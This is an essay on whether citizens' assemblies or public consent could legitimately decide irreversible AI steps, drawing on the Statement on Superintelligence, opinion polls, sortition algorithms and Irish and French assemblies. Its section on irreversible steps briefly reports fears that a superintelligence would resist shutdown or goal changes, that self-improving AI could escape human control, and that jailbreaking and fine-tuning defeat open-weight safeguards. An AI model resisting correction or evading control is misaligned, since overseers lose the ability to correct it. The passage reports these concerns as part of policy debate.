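# Could public deliberation and consent legitimately decide irreversible AI development?

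## Consent, legitimacy and irreversible steps in AI development

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, do most of that work. Several openly aim to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some decisions along the way may be irreversible, and they would affect people in every country and future generations. Political theorists have long asked what gives anyone the right to make such decisions for others. Public authorities have had to answer that question in practice, most thoroughly when convening citizens' assemblies and looking for places to bury nuclear waste.

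### Consent and legitimacy

Consent is permission that makes acceptable something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A patient who signs a form before an operation consents individually, and can refuse. A group consents collectively when it agrees through some procedure, and its agreement then covers the members who disagreed. If the flat owners in a building vote to replace the roof, those who voted no still pay their share because they accepted the voting rule when they bought their flats. Collective consent on a larger scale needs some similar prior acceptance of the decision rule, which is often hard to find.

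The patient and the flat owners give actual consent because they say yes. Hypothetical consent is a claim about what people would agree to if asked under suitable conditions. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim relies on it. Philosophers have used the same idea to justify whole states, though Ronald Dworkin objected that an imagined agreement binds nobody. The surgeon's case is persuasive because almost everyone wants to live and there is no time to ask. A developer who argues that people would welcome advanced AI if they understood it has a weaker case, because people can be asked and their answers differ.

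Legitimacy has two senses that are easy to confuse. A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide for others, and perceived legitimacy if the people affected accept that it made the decision rightly. A referee who secretly takes a bribe loses the right to decide the match even if both teams accept the result, and an honest referee keeps that right even if half the stadium boos. Surveys can measure acceptance, but establishing who has the right to decide requires an argument.

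The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input and output as sources of legitimacy, and Vivien Schmidt later added throughput between them. Input legitimacy depends on who had a say, as when a school lets parents vote on the uniform. Throughput legitimacy depends on how fairly the process ran, as when an employer asks every applicant the same questions. Output legitimacy depends on how good the result is. For example, most passengers accept a bus timetable they didn't vote on as long as the buses come.

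The usual case for building advanced AI is that it will bring benefits such as new medicines and faster growth. That justification works best where people can look at the results and change course. The results of an irreversible step arrive too late for that, so its justification has to depend more on who had a say and how fair the process was. A sceptic can reply that if nobody can repair a mistake, the quality of the decision matters more than usual, which is a reason to leave it to people who understand the technology. Which view is right depends a good deal on how well ordinary people judge a technical matter once they have had time and help.

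### Which steps are irreversible

A step is irreversible if people could not later undo its effects by any means they could bear. Most decisions about AI are far from irreversible. If a company forbids its chatbot to give advice on drug doses, it can drop the rule the next day or tighten it after complaints, although someone may suffer lasting harm in the meantime.

Publishing model weights is the clearest irreversible step. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, notes that developers cannot recall them after release. Users can also bypass the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (further training on new examples) or jailbreaking (writing prompts that defeat the safeguards). If they run the model privately, they can switch off any filters outside it. Misuse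 of open-weight models is harder both to prevent and to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, which summarises the International AI Safety Report 2026.

Releasing a model's weights is final, but how much that matters depends on the model. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after better models have appeared. Most models can't do this, and open release has the benefits of spreading control beyond a few companies and letting outside researchers study the systems. *Beyond the Binary* therefore recommends tiers of openness that depend on a rigorous risk assessment. The release of weights is convenient for anyone who wants a public decision, because there is a definite moment beforehand at which to ask for one.

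**Letting AI systems take over AI research** has no single moment of decision. Engineers hand over some of the coding, then the experiments, then the choice of what to try next, until AI systems are largely designing their own successors (recursive self-improvement). Early on, a company can reverse this by giving the work back to its staff. Reversal gets harder as fewer people understand how the systems work and as rivals that kept going pull ahead. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter by critics of the AI company Anthropic, accuses it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The letter gives no evidence for this charge, but it identifies a decision a company can make without announcing it, through small steps that each look like ordinary management.

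**Building superintelligence** is the most disputed step. Those who fear it expect that a system far more capable than its makers would resist being switched off or having its goals changed, which would make the step impossible to undo. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that such machines would have no intrinsic drive to preserve themselves. If LeCun is right, the operators could turn off a particular system, but they could not erase the knowledge of how to build one or easily reverse the shift in power towards whoever built it first.

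Waiting can also do permanent harm. A government can lift a prohibition on AI development later, but by then people may have died of diseases that AI might have cured. How people weigh those deaths against the risk of building AI depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance near zero will see delay as the irreversible harm, and a public process would have to hear that case too.

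### Who decides now, and the Statement on Superintelligence

AI companies currently make these decisions, with partial government oversight. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that Congress had passed no federal AI law by late October 2026. Instead, there is a mixture of state laws and voluntary commitments. Even some company leaders have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Trump has resisted, citing competition with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

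The best-known demand that the public should have a say is the Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until two conditions are met: most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the plan has "strong public buy-in". The statement contains only this demand and a short paragraph of context.

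The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists an unusually politically mixed group of signatories. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Prince Harry. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* put the total at almost 65,000 by the end of that month, and the institute later counted 134,015.

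Both conditions must be met, so the prohibition would stay if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still refused it, or if the public wanted it but scientists doubted its safety. Not every signatory seems to have read the proposal this way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which fits the first condition but omits the second. The threshold also varies. The context paragraph describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin uses "most cognitive tasks", a lower threshold that developers would reach sooner.

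### What the polls asked

The Institute released a poll alongside the Statement, and it has been widely quoted for finding that 64% of Americans oppose developing superhuman AI under present conditions and 5% favour the status quo. The figures come from *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read about enormous benefits and extreme risks, and were told that many AI researchers expect the jump from expert-level to superhuman AI to take perhaps months or even weeks. Most of this is even-handed, though the claim about speed may have nudged people towards caution.

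The 64% combines two different positions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Neither answer involves public agreement, so the figure supports the Statement's first condition but doesn't measure support for the second.

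The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) explains that the 5% covers only people who answered that development should go ahead "as quickly as possible". But Bryson Gillette counted 16% as "bought in", a group that also includes people who would leave development to normal business processes. Their answer arguably describes the status quo better than the one the Institute labelled "status quo". When the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", the 95% included those who favoured normal business processes, along with everyone who was ambivalent or unsure.

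Two further results bear on whether the public could decide well. Among respondents who scored high on a test of their knowledge of what AI can already do, 72% were "not bought in" to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored low. This counts against the idea that people object only because they do not understand, although those who work in AI or rate themselves as experts were more open to unrestricted development. Many people who want superintelligence restrained also apparently want experts to make the decisions. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, the top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth.

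Later polls produced different results mostly because their questions differed. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) tested something close to the Statement, with both conditions in one sentence, and 69% of likely voters agreed while 9% disagreed. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. When standards weren't an option, they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. In September 2026 CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Mousicos describes a Bryson Gillette survey from the same month in which 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The Ortutay and Sanders story also reports a figure of 64%, but that is the share who think AI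 is developing "too fast".

In all of these polls, few Americans want developers to proceed without rules. Support for a prohibition is much less firm, and it shrinks when a milder option is available. None of the polls amounts to consent or to a refusal of it. Respondents give a first reaction, usually in a few minutes, to a question someone else wrote, and their answers bind no one. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, said that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether this was OK, and added, "We did", but the Institute had asked only 2,000 adults in one country.

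### The missing procedure

The Statement does not explain how anyone would establish "strong public buy-in". It does not specify which public must agree, how large a majority is needed, what people should know before they answer, who would ask them, or whether they could change their minds afterwards. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, whose text appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the condition almost word for word.

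Some of the Statement's defenders think the vagueness is harmless. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the exchange that followed its release. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that any concrete version of the policy would be unpleasant to sign, because preventing superintelligence everywhere would take a global body with essentially unchecked power. The writer Scott Alexander answered that people can first show that they share a goal and work out plans later. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a rule on child labour is far easier to carry out.

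Tegmark's comparison is fair as a defence of campaigning. It helps less with the second condition, because what that condition requires depends mostly on the procedure used to meet it. "Buy-in" can mean that people weighed a proposal and agreed to it, or merely that someone sold it to them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, recalls hearing colleagues say "We need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at the human level), since otherwise the public would be angry and stop them. Under the second meaning, a successful advertising campaign would satisfy the condition. Few of the signatories can have meant this, but the wording allows it.

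### Two working models

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who study an issue, deliberate and vote on recommendations. Organisers usually adjust the lottery, called sortition, so that the group matches the wider population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. Smaller versions, such as citizens' juries, work in the same way, and all of them are known as mini-publics. Governments have convened assemblies on abortion, climate policy and assisted dying. Unlike a poll, an assembly could supply a judgement that people reach after hearing evidence and one another. Its authority is weak, however, because its members have no mandate from the people who were not in the room, and its recommendations are seldom binding, so those they address can usually decline to carry them out without penalty.

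Consent-based siting gives communities a real power to refuse a facility, usually a deep geological repository. In a repository, an operator permanently seals nuclear waste in tunnels hundreds of metres underground, because the waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years. The authorities consider only places where the host community, which may be a municipality, an Indigenous nation or a region, agrees to take the facility. Agreement usually comes in stages, with a right to withdraw until some late point. Of the decisions governments have put to local people, this comes closest to consent to an irreversible step. But a repository has a fixed location, so it is at least possible to identify the people whose agreement counts. For superintelligence, nobody can identify such a group smaller than the whole world's population.

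## How citizens' assemblies work and what became of their decisions

Governments have convened many citizens' assemblies. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes them, cites a count of 733 mini-publics, such as citizens' assemblies, between 1986 and October 2023. The count comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Most assemblies follow similar steps. Ireland's assembly on abortion, which met in 2016 and 2017, is a useful example because its detailed voting results are public and a referendum later put the issue to the whole electorate.

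### Setting the question

Members of a citizens' assembly seldom choose their own subject. In July 2016 both houses of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, passed resolutions that set up Ireland's assembly and listed its topics. The most contentious was the Eighth Amendment, which voters had added to the constitution in 1983 to give the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. The assembly's chair, the former Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy, began her evidence to a parliamentary committee by saying that the assembly's mandate came from parliament (Oireachtas, 2017).

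Whoever sets the question can rule out answers before anyone has discussed them. France's climate convention of 2019–2020 had to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% by 2030. Its members could argue about how to reach the target but not about whether to have it. The French convention on the end of life, which began in 2022, had the more open question of whether the existing law suited the situations dying people face or needed to change. If a government asked an assembly how to develop superintelligence safely, the members would have no obvious way to answer that nobody should develop it.

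A government can also use an assembly to put off a decision. In October 2016 a left-wing opposition group introduced a bill to repeal the Eighth Amendment, and the governing Fine Gael party opposed it, arguing that it would pre-empt the assembly. In a compromise, the government's side agreed that parliament would set up a committee in advance to deal with the assembly's report, with a strict six-month deadline. Without such a commitment, an assembly cannot make anyone reply to its report.

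### Invitations and volunteers

Organisers usually start by sending thousands of invitations, and few people accept. Climate Assembly UK, which House of Commons committees convened in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households. About 1,750 people volunteered for 110 places, a response rate of just under 6%. Volunteers tend to be more educated and more interested in the subject than the general population, and they need several free weekends. Many organisers pay members for their time, which helps people on low incomes take part, but the Irish assembly covered only expenses.

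More people drop out between selection and the first meeting. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) found that across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, dropout was disproportionately high among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education. Sudden illness or a loss of childcare is harder to overcome on a small income. Organisers keep alternates on standby to replace people who drop out. Assos and colleagues propose using data from past assemblies to predict who is likely to drop out, and choosing alternates accordingly. In tests on real data, their method kept panels more representative with fewer alternates.

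In Ireland, 17 of the original 99 members withdrew before the first working meeting, and substitutes took their places. In early 2018, after the work on abortion had ended, the organisers removed seven replacement members because an employee of the polling company had found them through acquaintances instead of by lottery.

### How the lottery balances quotas and equal chances

Organisers correct the skew among volunteers with quotas, which are upper and lower limits on the number of members from each group. In an example from Assos and colleagues, a 100-person panel for Wisconsin might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, and also 30 to 36 people with a college degree and 64 to 70 without one.

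Quotas conflict with another ideal of sortition, that every volunteer should have the same chance of selection. Suppose 500 people volunteer for the Wisconsin panel and half of them have degrees. If 33 places go to the 250 graduates and 67 to the 250 non-graduates, each graduate has a 13% chance and each non-graduate 27%. As *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) explains, a skewed pool makes exactly equal chances impossible, so the aim is to make them as equal as the quotas allow.

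If the quotas cover only one trait, the organisers can hold a separate draw in each group. Quotas for several traits involve overlapping groups, so filling one quota affects the others. Older software filled the seats one at a time, favouring whichever group was furthest behind its quota. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that this method guaranteed nobody a minimum chance of selection, and could leave people with a particular combination of traits almost no chance.

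Newer algorithms choose among whole panels. In outline, they work like this:

1. Find panels that satisfy every quota at once.
2. Give each of those panels a probability, as if handing out lottery tickets to panels.
3. Add up, for each volunteer, the probabilities of all the panels that include them. The total is that person's chance of selection.
4. Adjust the probabilities until the volunteers' chances are as even as possible, then draw one panel.

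A small example shows why "as even as possible" has more than one meaning. A panel of two must contain one man and one woman, and one graduate and one non-graduate. There are 13 volunteers, ten of them graduates. Only two kinds of pair fit the quotas: a graduate man with a non-graduate woman, or a graduate woman with a non-graduate man. The organisers have to decide how often to pick each kind. No choice gives all the volunteers an equal chance, which would be about 15%.

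| Volunteers | Raise the lowest chance | Reduce the highest chance | Make every valid pair equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 graduate men | 10% | 8% | 11% |
| 2 graduate women | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| 2 non-graduate women | 40% | 33% | 44% |
| 1 non-graduate man | 20% | 33% | 11% |

The Leximin rule raises the lowest chance of selection, which protects volunteers from near-exclusion, but *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes how people can exploit it. In the small example, a graduate woman who concealed her degree would raise her own chance from 10% to about 30%, and in bad cases a lie can guarantee selection. Under Minimax, which reduces the highest chance, the same lie would raise her chance only from 17% to 25%, though Minimax can leave other volunteers with very low chances. The last column follows *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), which proposes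 making the draw as random as the quotas permit. This is equivalent to drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas. The method is easy to explain to the public, but here it leaves graduate women with a 6% chance.

These differences matter less than the fact that quotas correct only for traits that somebody has measured, which no algorithm can change. Two retired farmers of the same age may match on every quota, but only the one who likes the idea of debating for five weekends will be in the pool. Organisers can add quotas on opinions, like the party quotas in the Wisconsin example. The Irish organisers balanced sex, age, region and social class, but not views on abortion, so they could not rule out that the assembly leaned liberal or conservative from the start.

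### Evidence, discussion and votes

The Irish members eventually spent five weekends on abortion. They heard and questioned experts, talked in small groups, and then met again as a full group. The public sent more than 13,000 submissions. After asking the members for their views, Laffoy picked 17 organisations to address them, including the Catholic bishops, the Pro Life Campaign, Amnesty International and Doctors for Choice.

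Choosing the experts gives organisers nearly as much influence as choosing the question. Two obstetricians and three lawyers advised the Irish assembly on abortion, and the politician Mattie McGrath complained that two of the five had already criticised the existing law. This problem is hard to avoid entirely, because people who know a subject well usually have opinions about it. But organisers can appoint advisers who disagree with one another, and broadcast the sessions so that outsiders can judge the balance, as the Irish assembly did.

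Drafting varies more from country to country. In France's climate convention, members worked in thematic groups and wrote detailed proposals, which lawyers helped turn into legal text. In Ireland, members mostly voted on options listed on ballot papers. A copy of one draft, the Citizens' Assembly's *Draft Full Ballot Paper* (2023), lists eight possible reasons for an abortion. The options for each were never, up to 12 weeks, up to 22 weeks, no time limit, or "Prefer not to state an opinion". The ballot that members voted on listed thirteen reasons.

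Members voted in sequence, with each vote depending on the one before. They first rejected keeping the constitutional clause unchanged, by 79 to 12. They then voted 50 to 39 to replace or amend it rather than simply delete it, and 51 to 38 that the new text should let parliament make the law. The preference for replacement caused some confusion because campaigners had long demanded "repeal", according to I-CONnect's *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*. Members wanted to make sure parliament had the power to liberalise the law, but at that point in the sequence their vote for replacement looked cautious.

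### Ireland's abortion referendum

Irish Legal News' *Citizens' Assembly backs liberalisation of abortion law* reports the well-known result that 64% of members supported access to abortion with "no restriction as to reasons" and 36% opposed it. These percentages exclude seven members who gave no opinion. Of the 88 who cast ballots, 29 answered "never", 25 would allow such access up to 12 weeks, 23 up to 22 weeks and 4 without any time limit. The 52 in favour were 64% of those who took a side and 59% of everyone who voted.

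In December 2017 the parliamentary committee replied that the clause should be removed, according to the Oireachtas' *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution publishes report* (2017). The government then proposed replacing it with a power for parliament to regulate abortion, and said it planned to allow abortion up to 12 weeks without a stated reason. On 25 May 2018 voters approved the change by 66.4% to 33.6% on a turnout of 64%. The 12-week limit was close to the middle of the assembly's opinion. Just over half of the members who favoured allowing abortion without a stated reason would have allowed it after 12 weeks, but they were a minority of the whole assembly.

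A week after the assembly voted, the journalist Mary Minihan reported that politicians generally agreed it had been too liberal for "middle Ireland", but the referendum proved them wrong. Supporters of assemblies see this as the best evidence that 99 people chosen by lottery can identify what a country would accept when its elected representatives can't. Sceptics reply that Irish opinion had been moving for years and that the assembly probably detected a majority rather than creating one. They may well be right, but detecting a majority would still be useful where nobody can hold a referendum.

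The wider Irish record is mixed. An earlier Constitutional Convention, with 66 citizens and 33 politicians, recommended same-sex marriage, and voters approved it in May 2015 by 62% to 38%. The same day, they voted 73% to 27% against the convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidents.

### Ireland's failed referendums of 2024

The Irish government had much less success with the recommendations of its Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality, which reported in 2021. In referendums on 8 March 2024, 67.7% of voters rejected a new definition of the family and 73.9% rejected a new clause on care. Neither amendment used the assembly's wording.

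The constitution protects the family "founded on marriage". The assembly recommended protecting private and family life without limiting this to married families. The government's text instead covered families founded on marriage or on "other durable relationships", and ministers had trouble explaining which relationships would count as durable. The assembly also wanted to replace an old clause about mothers' duties in the home with a gender-neutral one that would oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. The government's amendment covered only care by family members for one another, and required the state to "strive" to support it.

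Some disabled people and carers thought this turned a promise of help into a statement that care was the family's job, so they could agree with the assembly and still vote no. The government also left out the assembly's proposal for an explicit constitutional guarantee of gender equality, and hurried the two amendments through parliament.

The assembly's own wording might also have lost, since some voters opposed any change to these articles and others disliked the government or found the proposals confusing. But the assembly had never approved the text that people voted on. A simple precaution would be to recall the members before a referendum and ask whether the final wording still matches what they meant.

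### France's climate convention

President Emmanuel Macron announced the climate convention after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over fuel taxes. Its 150 members produced 149 proposals. Their report was 500 pages long, according to Mehr Demokratie's *France legalises assisted dying following a citizens' assembly*. Macron had made an unusually strong promise to pass the proposals on "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations.

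In June 2020 Macron accepted 146 of the members' proposals and rejected three: a lower speed limit on motorways, a tax on dividends and a change to the constitution's preamble. Ministers and parliament later weakened many of the others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half. Macron also promised a referendum on adding climate protection to the first article of the constitution, but it never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

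In spring 2021, while the main climate bill was still before parliament, the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted about 10% of the convention's proposals unchanged and 37% in a weaker form, and had dropped 53%. Ministers reported a much higher success rate because they included measures they had adopted only in part. At their last session, in February 2021, the convention's members rated the government's handling of their proposals an average of 3.3 out of 10.

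Elected politicians had good grounds to alter some of the proposals, because Parliament answers to voters and the 150 people chosen by lottery do not. Many members were angry because Macron had not fully kept his promises. They would have had less reason to feel cheated by the partial adoption of their proposals if he had never promised more.

### France's end-of-life convention

The next French convention, on the end of life, came with no such promise. Its 184 members met for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023 and heard more than 60 speakers, including doctors, philosophers, patients and religious representatives, according to *Fin de vie* (2026) by CESE, the state advisory council that ran the convention. CESE reports that 75.6% of those voting favoured some form of assisted dying. The members also made 67 proposals, many about palliative care, and 92% approved the final report.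 A fair number of members who opposed assisted dying therefore seem to have accepted the report as an honest account of the discussion.

Parliament took more than three years to act. Macron's dissolution of the National Assembly in 2024 ended work on the first bill. The next government split the subject into separate bills on palliative care and assisted dying, although nearly 200 members of parliament asked it not to. Bürgerrat's *Draft law on assisted dying after citizens' assembly* reports an objection that a split contradicted the convention's conclusions.

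The palliative care law of 26 May 2026 passed almost unanimously. Lombard (2026), in *Lois sur la fin de vie*, doubts that it will add much, since a 1999 law had already promised a right to such care. She thinks the real change is its emphasis on care at home and in nursing homes.

Assisted dying divided parliament far more than it had divided the convention. The Senate rejected the bill three times, and a joint committee of the two houses failed to find a compromise. The National Assembly finally passed it alone on 15 July 2026, by 291 votes to 241 with 29 abstentions, according to Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026). To qualify, a patient must be an adult with a serious, incurable illness at an advanced stage and be able to make a free and informed choice. Their suffering must either resist treatment or be unbearable to them. A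 doctor decides after consulting a panel, and the patient must then wait at least two days before confirming. The German broadcaster DW adds that psychological suffering alone does not qualify.

The law is narrower than the version most popular in the convention. Around 40% of the members who voted there wanted patients to choose between taking a lethal substance themselves and having someone else administer it. Another 28% preferred self-administration, with administration by another person only as an exception. Parliament chose the more restrictive model, and *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026* (2026), a legal summary by the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP), describes self-administration as the law's basic principle.

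On 14 August the Constitutional Council upheld the law with three reservations about how to interpret it, according to AP-HP's *Décision n° 2026-910 DC du 14 août 2026* (2026). Macron signed it, and it appeared in the official journal on 19 August, RTL's *L'aide à mourir entre officiellement dans le droit français* (2026) reported. But patients can't use it yet, because doctors need decrees on the procedure and the state has to set up an oversight commission and an information system. The health minister, Stéphanie Rist, says in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Aide à mourir* that the decrees will come out in January 2027 and that the law will apply from that month.

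A draft decree on the procedure for assisted dying became public at the start of December. Robillard (2026) reports in *Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir* that a request for assisted dying would lapse under the draft if the patient asks for palliative care and cannot get it. This should prevent anyone from choosing death because care was unavailable, but it could also leave a patient in pain without palliative care or assisted dying.

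### What deliberation does to knowledge and opinion

The Irish and French cases can't show how much deliberation changed members' minds, because nobody knows what those members would have thought if they hadn't taken part. Researchers have studied this question through experiments with comparison groups, mostly using events shorter than a national assembly.

In 2006, Kevin Esterling, Michael Neblo and David Lazer ran one of the better tests of whether deliberation increases knowledge. Twelve members of the US Congress discussed immigration policy online with small groups of their constituents, whom the researchers assigned at random. Those who took part learned more about the policy than those who did not. Most of the gain came from paying more attention to the subject outside the session, apparently because people prepare for a conversation they expect to matter. People who had known little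 about politics beforehand gained as much as the well informed, which is evidence against the view that only educated people benefit from deliberation.

The best-known study of opinions is America in One Room, which the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues held in Texas in September 2019. They gathered 523 registered voters for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. The participants read balanced briefings, talked in mixed groups with moderators and questioned experts from both parties. A comparison group of 844 people who did not attend answered the same survey questions.

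Some of the shifts were large. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%. The share of all participants who thought American democracy was working well doubled from 30% to 60%. Democrats and Republicans also felt warmer towards each other, while the comparison group changed much less. A year later, the researchers still found differences in political engagement and in how people voted.

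These figures probably overstate what deliberation would do for an average citizen. Participants had agreed to give up a weekend, and being flown to a hotel and treated as important may itself make people feel better about democracy. The study also can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the briefings and the experts. An earlier experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, by Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, dealt with part of this problem. The researchers had all the participants discuss two local issues in random order and questioned everyone halfway through. Discussion barely changed opinions on expanding the airport, which had been in the news for years. It had a much larger effect on opinions about sharing tax revenue between towns, which few people had thought about.

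Frontier AI is probably closer to the tax question for most people, since answers in the polls on superintelligence changed a good deal with the options offered. Members of an assembly on AI could therefore shift their views substantially, but a slanted briefing would do more damage than on a subject where they already had firm views.

Discussion can make opinions more extreme. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered about 60 people in Colorado into small groups, some made up of liberals from Boulder and others of conservatives from Colorado Springs. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Most became more extreme, and their members agreed more closely with one another afterward. The groups had no moderators, opposing experts or political opponents. An assembly drawn from one country or one professional circle could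 also become more extreme on any question where its members already leaned one way.

### Which of these decisions could be reversed

Almost everything these assemblies advised on was a rule that a later parliament or electorate could change. In Ireland, 66.9% of voters put the Eighth Amendment into the constitution in 1983, and 66.4% voted to remove it in 2018. Repeal could not undo what women had suffered under the clause in the meantime. Irish voters rejected two other proposed changes in 2024, and a future government can try again with better wording.

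Parliament can repeal even the French law on assisted dying, although the deaths it allows are final. Under the law, each patient makes that irreversible choice individually and has the right to refuse at any point, so someone who thinks the convention was badly mistaken never has to ask for help to die. If a company released the weights of a dangerous model, or built a superintelligence that nobody could switch off, people who objected could not opt out in this way.

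Climate policy is closer to the AI case, since carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries and affects people everywhere. But the French convention advised on measures that a government can reverse within months, such as a flight ban or a subsidy cut. The mini-public that came closest to voting on an irreversible step was a 2016 citizens' jury in South Australia, which considered whether the state should take in other countries' nuclear waste.

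## Why a random sample might have authority over everyone else

Citizens' assemblies usually only advise, so it matters little whether outsiders feel bound by them. An assembly that decided on an irreversible step would need authority over people who did not take part and may disagree. Supporters of sortition offer several arguments that it would have this authority, but most of these arguments justify something more modest.

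### Equal chances of power

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, is one of the best-known advocates of giving real power to assemblies chosen by lottery. Part of her case is that elections are unequal, because candidates have to stand out to win, and that usually takes money, connections or fame. Landa and Pevnick (2020) criticise this argument in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* but present it fairly, citing figures that show nearly half the members of the US Congress were millionaires and over 80% were men. A lottery would produce a body much more like the population, and its members would owe nothing to donors.

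But an equal chance of power is different from equal power. Suppose a country picked one adult by lot to be dictator for a year. Everyone would have had the same chance, yet hardly anyone would think this gave the winner a right to rule the rest. An assembly of 99 is far better than a dictator because it contains many kinds of people, but then its authority comes from that mix rather than from the equal chances.

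Each person's chance of being selected is also tiny. An Irish voter had roughly a 1 in 33,000 chance of a seat in the assembly that discussed abortion, and an adult would have about a one in six million chance of a seat in a world assembly of 1,000 people. According to democracy.community, Landemore answers that in a system with many local and national assemblies, most people could expect to serve at some point in their lives. That is a reasonable answer for ordinary politics, where people who miss one draw can hope for another, but a decision that nobody could later reopen would have only one draw.

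### The problem-solving power of diverse groups

Landemore also argues that ordinary people chosen at random would decide well. *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (Landemore, 2012) builds on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. The theorem holds that, under certain conditions, a random group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individual ones, because the best tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places.

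She illustrates the idea with three French members of parliament choosing a city for a trial programme. The best choice is Caen, worth 10 points. All three know of Caen, but none thinks of it first. One proposes Marseille (7) because the programme needs a big city, and another says Paris (8) would be better. The third objects that Paris is expensive and that a medium-sized city such as Grenoble (9) would do just as well. This prompts the first to suggest Caen, which is also medium-sized and less polluted. If all three had thought like the first, they might have stopped at Marseille.

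The theorem has four conditions:

- The problem is hard.
- Every member is reasonably competent.
- Members get stuck on different wrong answers, so that the best answer is the only one that satisfies them all.
- The group has more than a handful of members and comes from a large pool.

The theorem also assumes that people can recognise a better answer when they hear it. Landemore admits that her argument is purely theoretical and that applying it to real democracies would take further work.

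The oracle is the hardest assumption to meet in a decision about superintelligence. Another of Landemore's examples is a neighbourhood in New Haven, Connecticut, where residents wanted to stop muggings on a bridge. They could try one measure and, if the muggings continued, try another. Nobody can test an irreversible step this way. People also disagree about what would count as a good result, so a proposal that one member considers an obvious improvement may seem worse to another.

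Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company may release a model's weights, raise a further difficulty. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* shows that the theorem's assumptions cannot all hold when there are only two options. If the problem is hard for everyone, every member can get stuck on the worse option, and so can the whole group. If one member never gets stuck there, that person will always find the right answer and doesn't need the group.

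*The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* offers a different model that needs no oracle. In this model, random selection makes better use of diversity than elections or rule by the most knowledgeable, but diversity alone isn't enough to show that democratic deliberation beats every undemocratic alternative. All this supports asking an assembly to look for options and conditions that specialists have missed much more than it supports letting the assembly cast the final vote.

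### What an informed public would think

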